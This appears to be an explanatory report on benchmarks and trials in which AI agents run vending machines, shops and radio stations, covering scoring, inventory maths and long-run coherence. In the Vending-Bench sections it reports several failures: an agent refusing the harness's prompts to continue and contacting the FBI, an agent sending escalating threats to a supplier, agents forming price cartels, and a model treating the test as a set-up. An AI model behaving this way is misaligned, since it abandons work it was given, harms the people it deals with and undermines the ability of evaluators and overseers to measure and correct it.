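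The scoring also favours raising money. The formula counts cash in full and subtracts neither debt nor the value that existing owners give up when the company sells new shares. Cash made up about 90% of the experts' final score. The published rules don't make a large request less likely to succeed than a small one. The experts received around $70 million per successful request, for a company that had started with $15 million. Qwen3.5-9B had slightly more successful requests but received about $24 million for each, so much of the difference between its total and the experts' came from asking for less. GPT-5.4 often chose not to raise money because it wanted to avoid diluting the shareholders, which would matter to a real owner but doesn't affect the score.

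So the scores are weak evidence of which agent would run a real lender best. Survival is a better measure, because any owner needs a finance chief who notices when cash is running out.

Other simulators help show whether a weakness is general or specific to this one. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives an agent $1 million and a software company with no customers, and scores the agent on its cash after 500 days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer this from sales, cancellations and social media. It can also pay for market research, which may reveal new groups of customers. The company has no revenue until the agent spends money to attract customers, so holding on to the starting money is not enough.

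Among newer models, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million, counting each model's best of three runs. Even these three did not consistently make a profit, and every model finished below a rule-based baseline. The people who wrote the rules presumably knew how the simulator worked, which is a large advantage. Still, a company considering an agent for such a job should check whether a simple fixed policy would do better.

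The models' habits also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting spending and preserving cash early but never finished above its starting balance, so early caution did not lead to success in this simulator. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, then became passive once it had a cushion, and lost all its customers partway through. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run. *YC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents learn from losses. An agent runs a startup for a simulated year and has to work out from its own failed jobs which clients to avoid.

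Together, EnterpriseArena and CEO-Bench suggest that the models tested allocate resources poorly, though the best policy differs between the two benchmarks. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so the exact failure rates are probably out of date.

### Radio stations that spent money on arrival

Real businesses provide some evidence too, on a much smaller scale. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each a radio station, $20 and the same prompt, and told them to find their own sponsors. The agents chose the music and controlled the finances. Barrett Media (2026) reports that the stations earned only a few hundred dollars combined over roughly six months, and that the only real sponsorship deal was worth $45.

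In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes another deal, in which the station accepted a company's offer of about $250 for an advertising slot. Petersson also showed a chart of a station's daily income and spending. That station spent money almost as soon as it came in, often on new songs, and Petersson saw no sign of long-term planning.

Spending quickly can be reasonable for a radio station. It can play a song many times, so buying one is a kind of investment, and without rent or wages it needs less of a reserve than a shop does. The sums were also too small to pay for much else. But if the agent were weighing its options, it would sometimes save up for something larger, such as an advertising campaign. Spending that closely tracks income suggests that the agent is reacting to its account balance, a habit that would leave a shop with no money for rent.

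### No sales outside opening hours

An agent can also make a bad allocation because its own earlier choices limit what it can observe. Andon Labs asked the GPT-based agent running its Stockholm café to justify the opening hours. The agent analysed its sales and concluded that the hours were optimal because it had no sales outside them. Petersson pointed out that the café had never been open at any other time. The sales records therefore couldn't show whether anyone wanted coffee outside those hours.

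To find out, the café has to try different hours. This is exploration: accepting a likely short-term loss in order to learn something that improves later decisions. Its worth is the value of information,

expected result when deciding after the trial − expected result when deciding now

with the cost of the trial counted in the first term.

Suppose opening the café an hour earlier costs $30 a day in wages and power. The agent estimates a 20% chance that the extra hour would bring in $80 a day after ingredient costs, and an 80% chance that it would bring in only $10. The café would then gain $50 a day or lose $20, for an average loss of $6 a day. If the agent can't change its decision later, it should keep the present hours, which would add no gain or loss.

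A trial of ten working days would lose $60 on average and $200 at worst. The café would keep the new hours only if the trial went well, and would then gain $50 a day for the other 240 working days of the year, or $12,000. A 20% chance of that gain is worth $2,400, so the trial is worth about $2,340 after subtracting the average loss, even though the extra hour will probably lose money.

The trial's value depends heavily on how long the café can use the findings. With only five working days left after the trial, the expected gain would be $50, which is less than the trial costs. An agent should therefore explore less near the end of its lease than at the start.

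The calculation also depends on ten days being long enough to give a clear answer. Regular customers may take longer to notice the new hours, and some early sales may come from people who would otherwise have bought coffee later. The agent should therefore compare takings for the whole day, preferably over several weeks, and not just sales in the extra hour. It could also look for cheaper evidence first. If the first hour of the day is already busy, or the baristas often find people waiting at the door, the chance of success is probably higher than 20%.

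## Buying and holding stock

The stock on a shelf, like the café's opening hours, limits what an agent can learn from its sales. If ten sandwiches sell out by noon, the records show ten sales whether two or forty more customers came that afternoon. The agent also has to pay for stock before it knows what will sell, wait for delivery, and bear the loss on anything that spoils.

Ordering stock is a useful test for agents because operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, has well-established rules for it. A short program that follows these rules can serve as a baseline.

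### How much to order

The simplest case is a newspaper seller who buys copies in the morning and can't sell the leftovers the next day. A seller who orders too few copies loses the profit on each missed sale (the underage cost), and one who orders too many loses the purchase price of each leftover copy (the overage cost).

Suppose the seller is considering one more copy, and F is the probability that it won't sell. The copy is worth ordering if

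(1 − F) × underage cost > F × overage cost

F rises with each copy added, so the seller should keep adding copies until the two sides are equal, which happens when

F = underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost)

This is the newsvendor rule, and the fraction on the right is the critical ratio. The best order quantity is the level of demand whose cumulative probability equals that ratio.

Suppose a shop sells a sandwich whose daily demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the shop buys it for $2 and sells it for $5, a missed sale costs $3 and a leftover costs $2. The critical ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, and the best order is about 105. If the shop buys it for $4 instead, the ratio is 1/5 = 0.2 and the best order is about 83. The shop should then run out on four days out of five, because the $1 profit on each extra sale doesn't justify risking a $4 loss.

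An agent that always orders the average demand of 100 gives up about $1 of a possible $261 a day in the first case and $12 of a possible $72 in the second.

Models tend to order close to average demand. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), three models' orders clustered around the mean demand of 150, even where the best order was 225. For low-margin goods, the models often moved away from the best order. People make a similar mistake. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests models on the same kind of problem, describes how people start from a number at hand, such as average demand or the previous day's demand, and adjust from there.

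The overage cost is lower for goods that don't spoil. It is roughly the cost of storing a unit until the next period, so the critical ratio is often close to 1. A leftover candle can sell next month, so Andon Market's agent made a less serious mistake by over-ordering candles than it would have by over-ordering the same value of bread.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested whether models respond to this ratio. Their InventoryBench has 1,320 ordering problems, some with artificial demand and some with sales records from the clothing chain H&M. As the critical ratio rises, an agent should hold more stock and so have some left over more often. When the ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of periods in which Gemini 3 Flash had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, compared with a rise from 47% to 60% under a textbook rule. Gemini therefore ordered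 almost the same way whether a missed sale cost as much as storing a unit or 19 times as much. Much stronger models have come out since, so this weakness may have shrunk.

### Delivery delays and missing sales

If goods take weeks to arrive, an order has to cover demand until the next order could arrive. The usual solution is order-up-to replenishment. The shop sets a target level S and regularly orders enough to bring its total stock up to it:

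S = μL + zσ√L

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of demand per period. L is the delivery time plus the time between orders, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that matches the critical ratio. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) uses this formula as a simple policy to compare agents with. Demand is 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 4, delivery takes three weeks, and the policy orders weekly, so L is 4. The critical ratio is 20/21, which gives z = 1.67 and a target of

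20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 = 93.4

The square root appears because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out, so covering four weeks takes only twice as much spare stock as covering one.

When an agent decides how much to order, it has to count goods already on their way as well as those in the shop. If its target is 93 units and it has 30 in the shop and 60 in transit, it should order 3 more. If it leaves out the 60, it will order 63, and it may do the same next week. Baek and colleagues found that models can lose track of goods in transit, and that a model on its own did worst when every delivery took four periods.

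The formula also assumes that customers who find an empty shelf will wait for the next delivery. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the sales that the shop will lose before the delivery arrives. Suppose the shelf is empty, the next delivery is two weeks away, and 20 customers come each week. Those 40 customers will buy elsewhere, so they won't use up the new stock. The textbook formula still counts them, so a shop that follows it can order up to 40 units too many.

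Missing sales cause errors in the other direction. For the sandwich with an average demand of 100, an agent might set each order equal to its average recorded sales. If it stocks 100, it will sell about 92 a day on average, because it can't sell more than 100 on a busy day but does sell fewer on a slow one. If it then stocks 92, it will sell about 87. The agent keeps ordering less while its records seem to show falling demand. To avoid this, it has to treat sales on each sold-out day as a minimum for demand, or occasionally overstock to see how many it could sell. InventoryBench avoids the problem by reporting the full demand even when the shelf was empty.

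### Twenty vending machines

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines all these difficulties. One agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 Chinese yuan (CNY), empty machines and an empty warehouse. The machines are in places such as factories, universities, apartment blocks, hotels and offices, and the agent chooses their stock from 1,372 products.

The agent orders goods to a shared warehouse, where they normally arrive after three days. It then sends staff to load the machines, which costs 35 CNY per machine per day however much they load. Visiting all 20 machines once a week would cost about 18,000 CNY over the run. Visiting them every working day would cost more than 80,000 CNY, twice the starting capital. Each machine holds 200 units, and storage costs 0.03 CNY per unit per day. Goods expire 30 or 90 days after reaching the warehouse, and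 selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 CNY.

Customers' preferences differ between sites, and the agent never sees how many customers left without buying. Shi and colleagues estimated the simulator's demand from six months of sales at 99 real machines. When they compared the simulator with later sales at 67 of those machines, its total volume was within 0.7% of the actual total, but its weekly figures for individual machines were often well off. They had no such data on how customers respond to prices, so they set those responses themselves.

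The score is cash plus the purchase cost of all unexpired stock. The rule-based baseline estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, sets stock targets with the newsvendor ratio, and restocks each machine weekly by ordering up to the target. It chooses products by their past sales and adjusts prices through small trials. It uses only information that the agents can see.

Each model had three runs. The table gives the average results, with money in CNY.

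| | Final assets | Spread between runs | Stock wasted | Average shelf fill | Daily profit lost to pricing, per machine | Asset growth per dollar of model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | ±34,000 | 0.60% | 89% | 30.18 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based baseline | 211,000 | n/a | 0.17% | 65% | 4.32 | n/a |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | ±17,000 | 0.27% | 61% | 2.45 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | ±27,000 | 1.85% | 82% | 4.22 | 31,010 |
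| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | ±11,000 | 0.16% | 32% | 1.32 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | ±42,000 | 0.60% | 42% | 3.29 | 1,920 |

Every run made a profit. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline in all three of its runs, and none of the other 12 runs did, so one or two bad runs don't explain the other four models' lower averages. The baseline's result varied by only about 2,000 CNY across three different sequences of random demand. Kimi K3's spread was nearly half its average, although it faced the same simulated world each time.

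### Low waste and empty shelves

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, slightly less than the baseline, but it had little in its machines to waste. They were only a third full on average and completely empty on 25% of site-days (a site-day is one machine on one day). Often the warehouse held suitable goods that the agent had not sent anyone to load. Sonnet also earned the most gross profit relative to the value of its stock, which is easier for an agent that holds very little.

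The waste rate measures excess stock (overage, in the newsvendor model) but not sales lost to empty machines (underage). Unlike Sonnet, DeepSeek rarely ran out of stock. Its machines were empty on under 2% of site-days, but it wasted over ten times as large a share of its stock as Sonnet did. DeepSeek still finished about 31,000 CNY ahead, so in this simulation empty machines lost more money than waste did.

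The pricing measure is harder to interpret. It compares the agent's expected profit with the profit it could have expected from the same machine and goods at better prices found by a search. GPT-6.1 Sol did by far the worst, losing 30.18 CNY per machine per day, or about 109,000 CNY over the whole run, more than a third of its final assets. Some of this gap probably comes from how well stocked its machines were, since mispricing costs more when a machine is fuller. The figure also depends on the price responses that Shi and colleagues chose. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol probably set poor prices, because the other models with well-filled machines lost much less to pricing.

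Fuller shelves are plausibly part of the reason GPT-6.1 Sol still earned so much. In AutoVend, customers buy more from a full machine, and a product's appeal is proportional to the square root of how full the machine is, so a machine that is 89% full has about 17% more appeal than one that is 65% full. The newsvendor rule assumes that demand doesn't depend on stock, so the baseline doesn't add stock to attract customers. The agents' system prompt stated that a fuller machine sells faster, and GPT-6.1 Sol may have made better use of this.

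The winning agent also chose products better than the other four models, though slightly worse than the baseline. But it often put them in the wrong places. Shi and colleagues calculated that moving its chosen products between sites in the best way would have given a 7% improvement, compared with under 3% for the baseline.

### Profit per dollar of inference

Agents in AutoVend don't pay for inference, the running of a trained model. Dividing each agent's asset growth by its inference cost changes the ranking. DeepSeek gained 31,010 CNY per dollar, compared with 1,117 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol's assets grew 2.9 times as much as DeepSeek's, but its inference cost about 80 times as much, roughly $240 per run compared with $3.

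An owner with one network of machines would still do better with GPT-6.1 Sol, which would cost about $240 more and bring in about 175,000 CNY (roughly $25,000) more. The ratio matters more when a business is so small that the model's bill uses up much of the profit. In Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, for example, running the model cost about as much as the shop took in. The ratio would also matter to somebody who could run 80 networks with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6.1 Sol. The textbook program earned more than DeepSeek without using a model.

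The number of tool calls is a poor measure of cost. DeepSeek made three times as many calls as GLM-5.3-Flash but cost about a fifth as much.

### Four mistakes

Shi and colleagues also read the runs and described four mistakes in detail. They picked these as illustrations and did not measure how common each mistake was.

On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven machines with 49 allocations. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse didn't have enough of the requested products. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total but had not checked which products they were. After the rejection, it ended the day and waited for the next delivery.

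In another run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of these products had not sold in that period. The agent ordered 80 more units of one of them when the warehouse already held 2,158, which cost about 65 CNY a day to store. Those 2,158 units still counted towards the agent's score at their full purchase price until they expired, so the score may overstate how well an agent did if it holds a lot of stock that doesn't sell.

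DeepSeek sent staff to its machines too often. They visited a campus machine on day 125 and again on day 126, when they added only four units. The second visit cost 35 CNY, but the machine had earned only 5.14 CNY of gross profit since the first. The agent should have waited until the machine needed enough stock to justify the fee.

GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake it had already corrected. On day 163, the agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. After reading the error message, it sensibly sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests before correcting them in the same way.

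More experience did not clearly help the agents overall either. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 with days 136–165, and daily asset growth was lower in the later period in 13 of the 15 runs. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher storage and visit costs offset most of the gain. Weather and holidays differed between the periods, so the decline doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

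### A supermarket and online stores

Two other simulators show similar problems in larger shops. Like *MerchantBench* (2026), a year-long simulation of an online shop, both use real retail data.

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a supermarket with 96 products, five suppliers for each, and shelf space for 40 products. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent, so it would run out of cash in 50 days if it sold nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models for up to 180 days and reported the best run for each. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted all 180 days, and they finished with net worths of 24,351 and 10,121, both less than the starting cash.

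A fixed procedure finished with 131,510, but it is a less fair baseline than AutoVend's because it had access to each supplier's true quality and the effect of each news event. The agents had to infer these from returns, reviews and headlines. The procedure's ordering rule was crude, targeting about six days' expected sales for each product.

Much of its advantage may have come from thoroughness. It acted on 38 products a day, while the models acted on between 1 and 8, although the longest-lasting shops sold more than 30 different products a day. The models missed between 33% and 88% of the products that were selling best or had run out. GPT-5.5 nearly always looked up the relevant information before an order or price change, so a lack of research was not its problem. Across all runs, the models chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one only 22%, which led to more returns.

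*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent ¥100,000 and a year to run up to four online stores. The agent chooses from 6,886 products and haggles with suppliers, about a quarter of whom are frauds. It pays for stock immediately, but the platform holds the money from a sale for nine days after shipping, and the agent then has to withdraw it. In one example, an order of 40 items costs ¥2,447 and brings in its first cash on day 16. The run ends if the bank balance is negative for ten days in a row.

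The 18 models' average results ranged from ¥1,100 for Qwen3.5-Plus to ¥1.43 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. In one of them, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day and spent three fifths of its money on stock. It sold 1,428 units in 130 days, never earned back what it had spent, and went bankrupt in May. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt by day 17 in two of its five runs, before any money from sales had reached its account, but it still averaged ¥702,000 across all five.

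Agents could easily have avoided some of the shortages. They had negative bank balances on 177 mornings, and on 66 of those they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in their platform account. In EnterpriseArena, large reserves led to the highest profits, but here the two biggest earners kept the smallest average bank balances of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

Delayed feedback misled even an agent that checked its facts. GPT-5.5 had bought 12 phones from a supplier that secretly sold defective goods. Before ordering 20 more, it looked up the returns and found none. Only four phones had sold by then, and returns take three to seven days, so the lack of returns was very weak evidence that the phones worked. Ten days later, customers were returning half the units sold from that batch.

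E-Commerce Bench has no rule-based baseline, so GPT-5.6 Sol's fourteenfold gain doesn't show whether it managed stock well or whether profits were easy to make in the simulated market. The three simulators also value leftover stock differently. AutoVend counts it at full cost until it expires, RetailBench reduces its value as it ages, and E-Commerce Bench gives it no value at the end of the year. An agent that buys too much will look worst in E-Commerce Bench and best in AutoVend.

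### Could the agent run the textbook rule itself?

AutoVend's agents could query their database with SQL but had no tool for running their own programs. After looking up average sales, they had to work out orders and deliveries for 20 machines through their own reasoning. An agent that could write the baseline's program and leave it running might do much better.

Current models can write such a program. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of an ordering problem, a place to run Python code, and a single prompt with no hints about the solution. The model wrote one program for a class of problems in which customers don't wait and delivery times are fixed. On 19 test cases, its costs were on average 1.3% lower than those of the best previously reported method for each case. But the program received the exact demand pattern and costs each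 time, whereas a shop agent has to estimate them from its own incomplete sales records.

SabreAgent is closer to that situation, because it starts with only five past demand figures for each product. Liu and colleagues used a language model to help design the system but not to run it. SabreAgent scored 0.631 on InventoryBench, where 1 would mean meeting all demand with no leftovers. The best earlier entry, which consulted Gemini 3 Flash every period, scored 0.538. Most of the gain came from forecasting and ordering rules that the researchers wrote themselves, which scored 0.618 alone. The model contributed estimates of seasonal demand from product descriptions, such as "winter coat", and a limit on how much to reorder after a shipment goes missing.

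A program also fails when its assumptions are wrong. Some InventoryBench problems include shipments that never arrive, which the textbook rule cannot detect. The rule scored 0.154 on these problems. Gemini scored 0.353 alone and 0.385 when given the rule's suggestions, because the model could work out that an order had been lost. SabreAgent's program scored about 0.49 on the same problems because its designers knew that shipments could be lost and had it estimate how often. *InvEvolve* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model regularly writes new ordering programs and a selection procedure chooses which to run, with a trusted policy as a reference for safety.

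RetailBench suggests that the ability to run code is not enough to make an agent manage stock well. Its agents could run Python, and GPT-5.5 used Python for more than 80% of its tool calls but still neglected most of its products. The code could analyse data but not place orders or change prices, so the agent had to carry out each decision separately.

The four weaker models in AutoVend would probably get much closer to the baseline with a tool that could also place orders. A simple program could have prevented all four mistakes that Shi and colleagues describe by checking each product's stock and comparing the expected profit from a visit with its cost. The model would still have to choose products, try out prices, and notice when the program's assumptions no longer held. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline by 47% without such a tool, so for the strongest models the textbook rule may be more useful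 as a starting point than as a target.

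## Staying coherent over thousands of steps

Long-term coherence is an agent's ability to keep its decisions consistent with its goal, the facts and its earlier decisions over time. An agent makes each decision afresh from the text in its context window, so its later decisions can drift from any of these. By contrast, a program that reorders stock applies the same rule on day 300 as on day 3.

Coherence differs from skill at single steps. Emailing a supplier and refilling a machine are both easy, but an agent that does both well may still order drinks when its storeroom is full of them. Coherence also differs from memory capacity, since an agent may draw the wrong conclusion from an email it has just opened.

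### How errors add up

The simplest model of a long run assumes that every step has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before it. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is then

pⁿ

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 14% chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99%, the chance is 82%. Over 6,000 steps, the chances fall to 0.2% and 55%. Both agents would probably get a perfect score on a test of 100 separate steps, so the test would not distinguish them.

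But a business can survive plenty of errors if the agent notices and repairs them. Suppose an agent goes wrong with probability e at each step, and once it has gone wrong, it has a chance r at each step of putting things right. In the long run, the share of its steps that it spends in trouble is

e / (e + r)

An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has a 14% chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error, whatever its repair rate. With a repair rate of 10%, it is in trouble only 1% of the time and could run a shop. With a repair rate of 0.01%, it is in trouble 91% of the time, which is too often to run a shop.

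Errors are also not independent, because one false belief can produce many of them. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right makes two errors per 2,000 steps on average. If those errors come in clusters of 20 at the same average rate, only about one run in ten contains any, but the failures are more severe. Some errors are systematic. An agent that misunderstands how deliveries work can make the same mistake with every order.

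### The first Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson released the original Vending-Bench in February 2025. They built it from tasks that are simple individually, so that a failure would more likely reflect a loss of coherence than a lack of skill. Many of the failures happened because the agent misunderstood a delivery.

The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a machine with 12 slots. It searched the web for wholesalers and emailed them orders. GPT-4o wrote their replies using real information about each company. The goods arrived a few days later. A second agent did the physical work of stocking the machine, collecting cash and setting prices, as the main agent instructed. The main agent saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could store notes elsewhere. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score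 was net worth, which counted unsold stock at its purchase price.

Each model had five runs. The table shows some of the results.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
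| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of five runs. The other two ended at $500 or less, so the successful three must have averaged at least $3,360. Gemini 1.5 Flash was even more erratic. One run did well, but the other four failed within days without making a sale.

The human baseline comes from only one person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand and played for five hours, getting through 67 simulated days. o3-mini finished only $63 ahead of this person, although it kept selling for 86 days on average. Backlund and Petersson expected people's results to vary much less than the models' did. Their main evidence was the participant's plausible but untested opinion that bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they played.

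### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began when the main agent saw an expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. Some deliveries came later in the day, so the second agent reported that it had nothing to load. The main agent only needed to wait and check again.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the system had failed and wrongly believed that ten days without a sale would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed an imaginary executive team and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It refused the harness's repeated prompts to continue while it still had $476 in the account.

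These errors were closely linked. The agent wrongly believed the business had closed, which would have made a continuing daily charge suspicious, so reporting it to the FBI was fairly sensible given the earlier mistake. The agent lost the run because it never went back to check its original belief.

Other models responded differently to similar misunderstandings. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It sent daily threats, giving 30 days' notice at first and eventually one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tool requests as ordinary text, which the harness could not carry out, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

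Recovery was possible but slow. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent wrote that its business had failed, then did nothing useful for more than 800 messages. It eventually worked out from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

### Was a full context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their context windows had filled up. Across nine models, the average day on which the window filled and the average day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. They also tried GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse.

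But with only nine averages, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, which is too wide to settle the question. Once the context window is full, each new message also pushes out an old one, and the agent starts to forget. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, five of them within 15 days, so forgetting may well have contributed to some failures.

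The runs are better evidence that memory was not the main cause. An agent that misreads a delivery date already has the date in its context, so a larger window would not help. The agents also made poor use of the memory storage they had. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business in its notes but never read any of them. In its most profitable run, it kept ordering new products when the machine was running low instead of restocking it with products already in storage.

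### A year with dishonest suppliers

The original test stopped after a fixed number of messages, so an agent that did more each day got through fewer days. Andon Labs changed this in Vending-Bench 2, which gives every agent that avoids bankruptcy a full simulated year. The starting money and daily fee are unchanged, but unsold stock no longer counts towards the score, so an agent has to sell it and collect the cash from the machine before the year ends.

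The market is also less friendly. Besides late deliveries and refund demands, the agent faces suppliers that may quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one deal and then try to switch it to a worse one. Even honest suppliers expect the agent to haggle, and reliable ones can go out of business. However, the agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the length of the run, the market, the tools and the scoring all changed.

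The best average score has tripled in a year.

| | Leading model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

The November 2026 figure comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Even this score is about a quarter of the $63,000 that, according to Epoch AI, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach.

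Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports solo and arena results separately, and lists Claude Opus 5's $11,182 as a solo score. Some press reports, including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), wrongly present it as the result of competition between agents. That competition takes place in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and some have formed price cartels. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished the July arena round with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400.

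A newer model doesn't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, well below Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November with $9,628. The Grok models improved from an average of $35 for Grok 4.3, which lost nearly all its starting money, to $10,537 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428 and cost $104 per run, while GPT-6 Astra cost $810 per run, so Sol would be the better choice for many owners.

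### Coherence is only part of the score

Andon Labs has observed that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to find good prices, either by haggling persistently or by looking for better suppliers. Only the steady tool use is clearly a matter of coherence, because an agent could follow one sensible plan all year and still score badly by paying too much for cola.

Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In one case, the model paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can.

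Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite problem. 新智元 reports that it recognised the simulation and recalled details of the demand model from the original Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a set-up. It paid 40% more for the same goods because its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices and it haggled weakly. It also had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs attributed only part of the low score to the model's caution, so it's hard to tell how much came from poor coherence.

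### What newer models have overcome

The best current models have largely overcome the breakdowns of early 2025, such as abandoning the business after a late delivery or spending most of a run unable to use their tools. An agent that did either for long could not have earned $15,000.

The spread between runs supports this. GPT-6 Astra's five runs averaged $15,515 ± $1,074. If one had ended at its $500 starting balance, the other four would have averaged about $19,270, and the ± figure would have been at least $3,750, whether Andon Labs reports a standard deviation or a standard error. The same arithmetic rules out such a run for every model in September's top ten, so none of their 50 runs ended at or below the starting balance. If each run had a 6% chance of ending that badly, all 50 would avoid it only about 5% of the time.

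The true rate may be somewhat higher, because a ranking by average score favours models that happened to avoid a disaster. The better note-taking and reminder tools may also explain some of the improvement. Agents still make smaller mistakes, as when one lost track of orders before Fortune's conference. But an agent that loses track of a few orders and keeps the business running is far more useful than one that shuts it down.

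### Idle shops and fixed strategies

An agent can also lose coherence gradually, without any breakdown. *MerchantBench*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, distinguishes two ways this happens. Some agents lose operational coherence and stop tending the shop. Others lose strategic coherence, staying busy but drifting from the goal or sticking to a strategy that isn't working.

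The agent runs an online shop for a simulated year, with 2,000 Chinese yuan (RMB) in cash, a deposit of RMB 1,000, and room to list 50 products at a time. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop buys it from a supplier immediately and receives the customer's money later. Refunds and bad reviews also come later and can lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells. The agent has two chances a day to act.

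The researchers ran each of eight models three times with each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds tools for planning, memory, running code and saving reusable procedures. The researchers also tested three people with no experience of running an online shop, and a rule-based baseline that removed inactive products every day and replaced them using a market report.

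In the table, "lowest activity" is the share of chances to act that the operator used during its least active 30 days.

| | Final net assets (RMB) | Orders | Lowest activity | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217,610 | 9,442 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 99% | 7,257 |
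| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 32% | 1,138 |
| Rule-based baseline | 24,480 | 1,605 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 23,960 | 3,398 | 18% | 969 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 11% | 815 |

The best combination of model and harness earned 27% of what the people earned, and 6 of the 16 combinations finished below the baseline. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap has probably narrowed.

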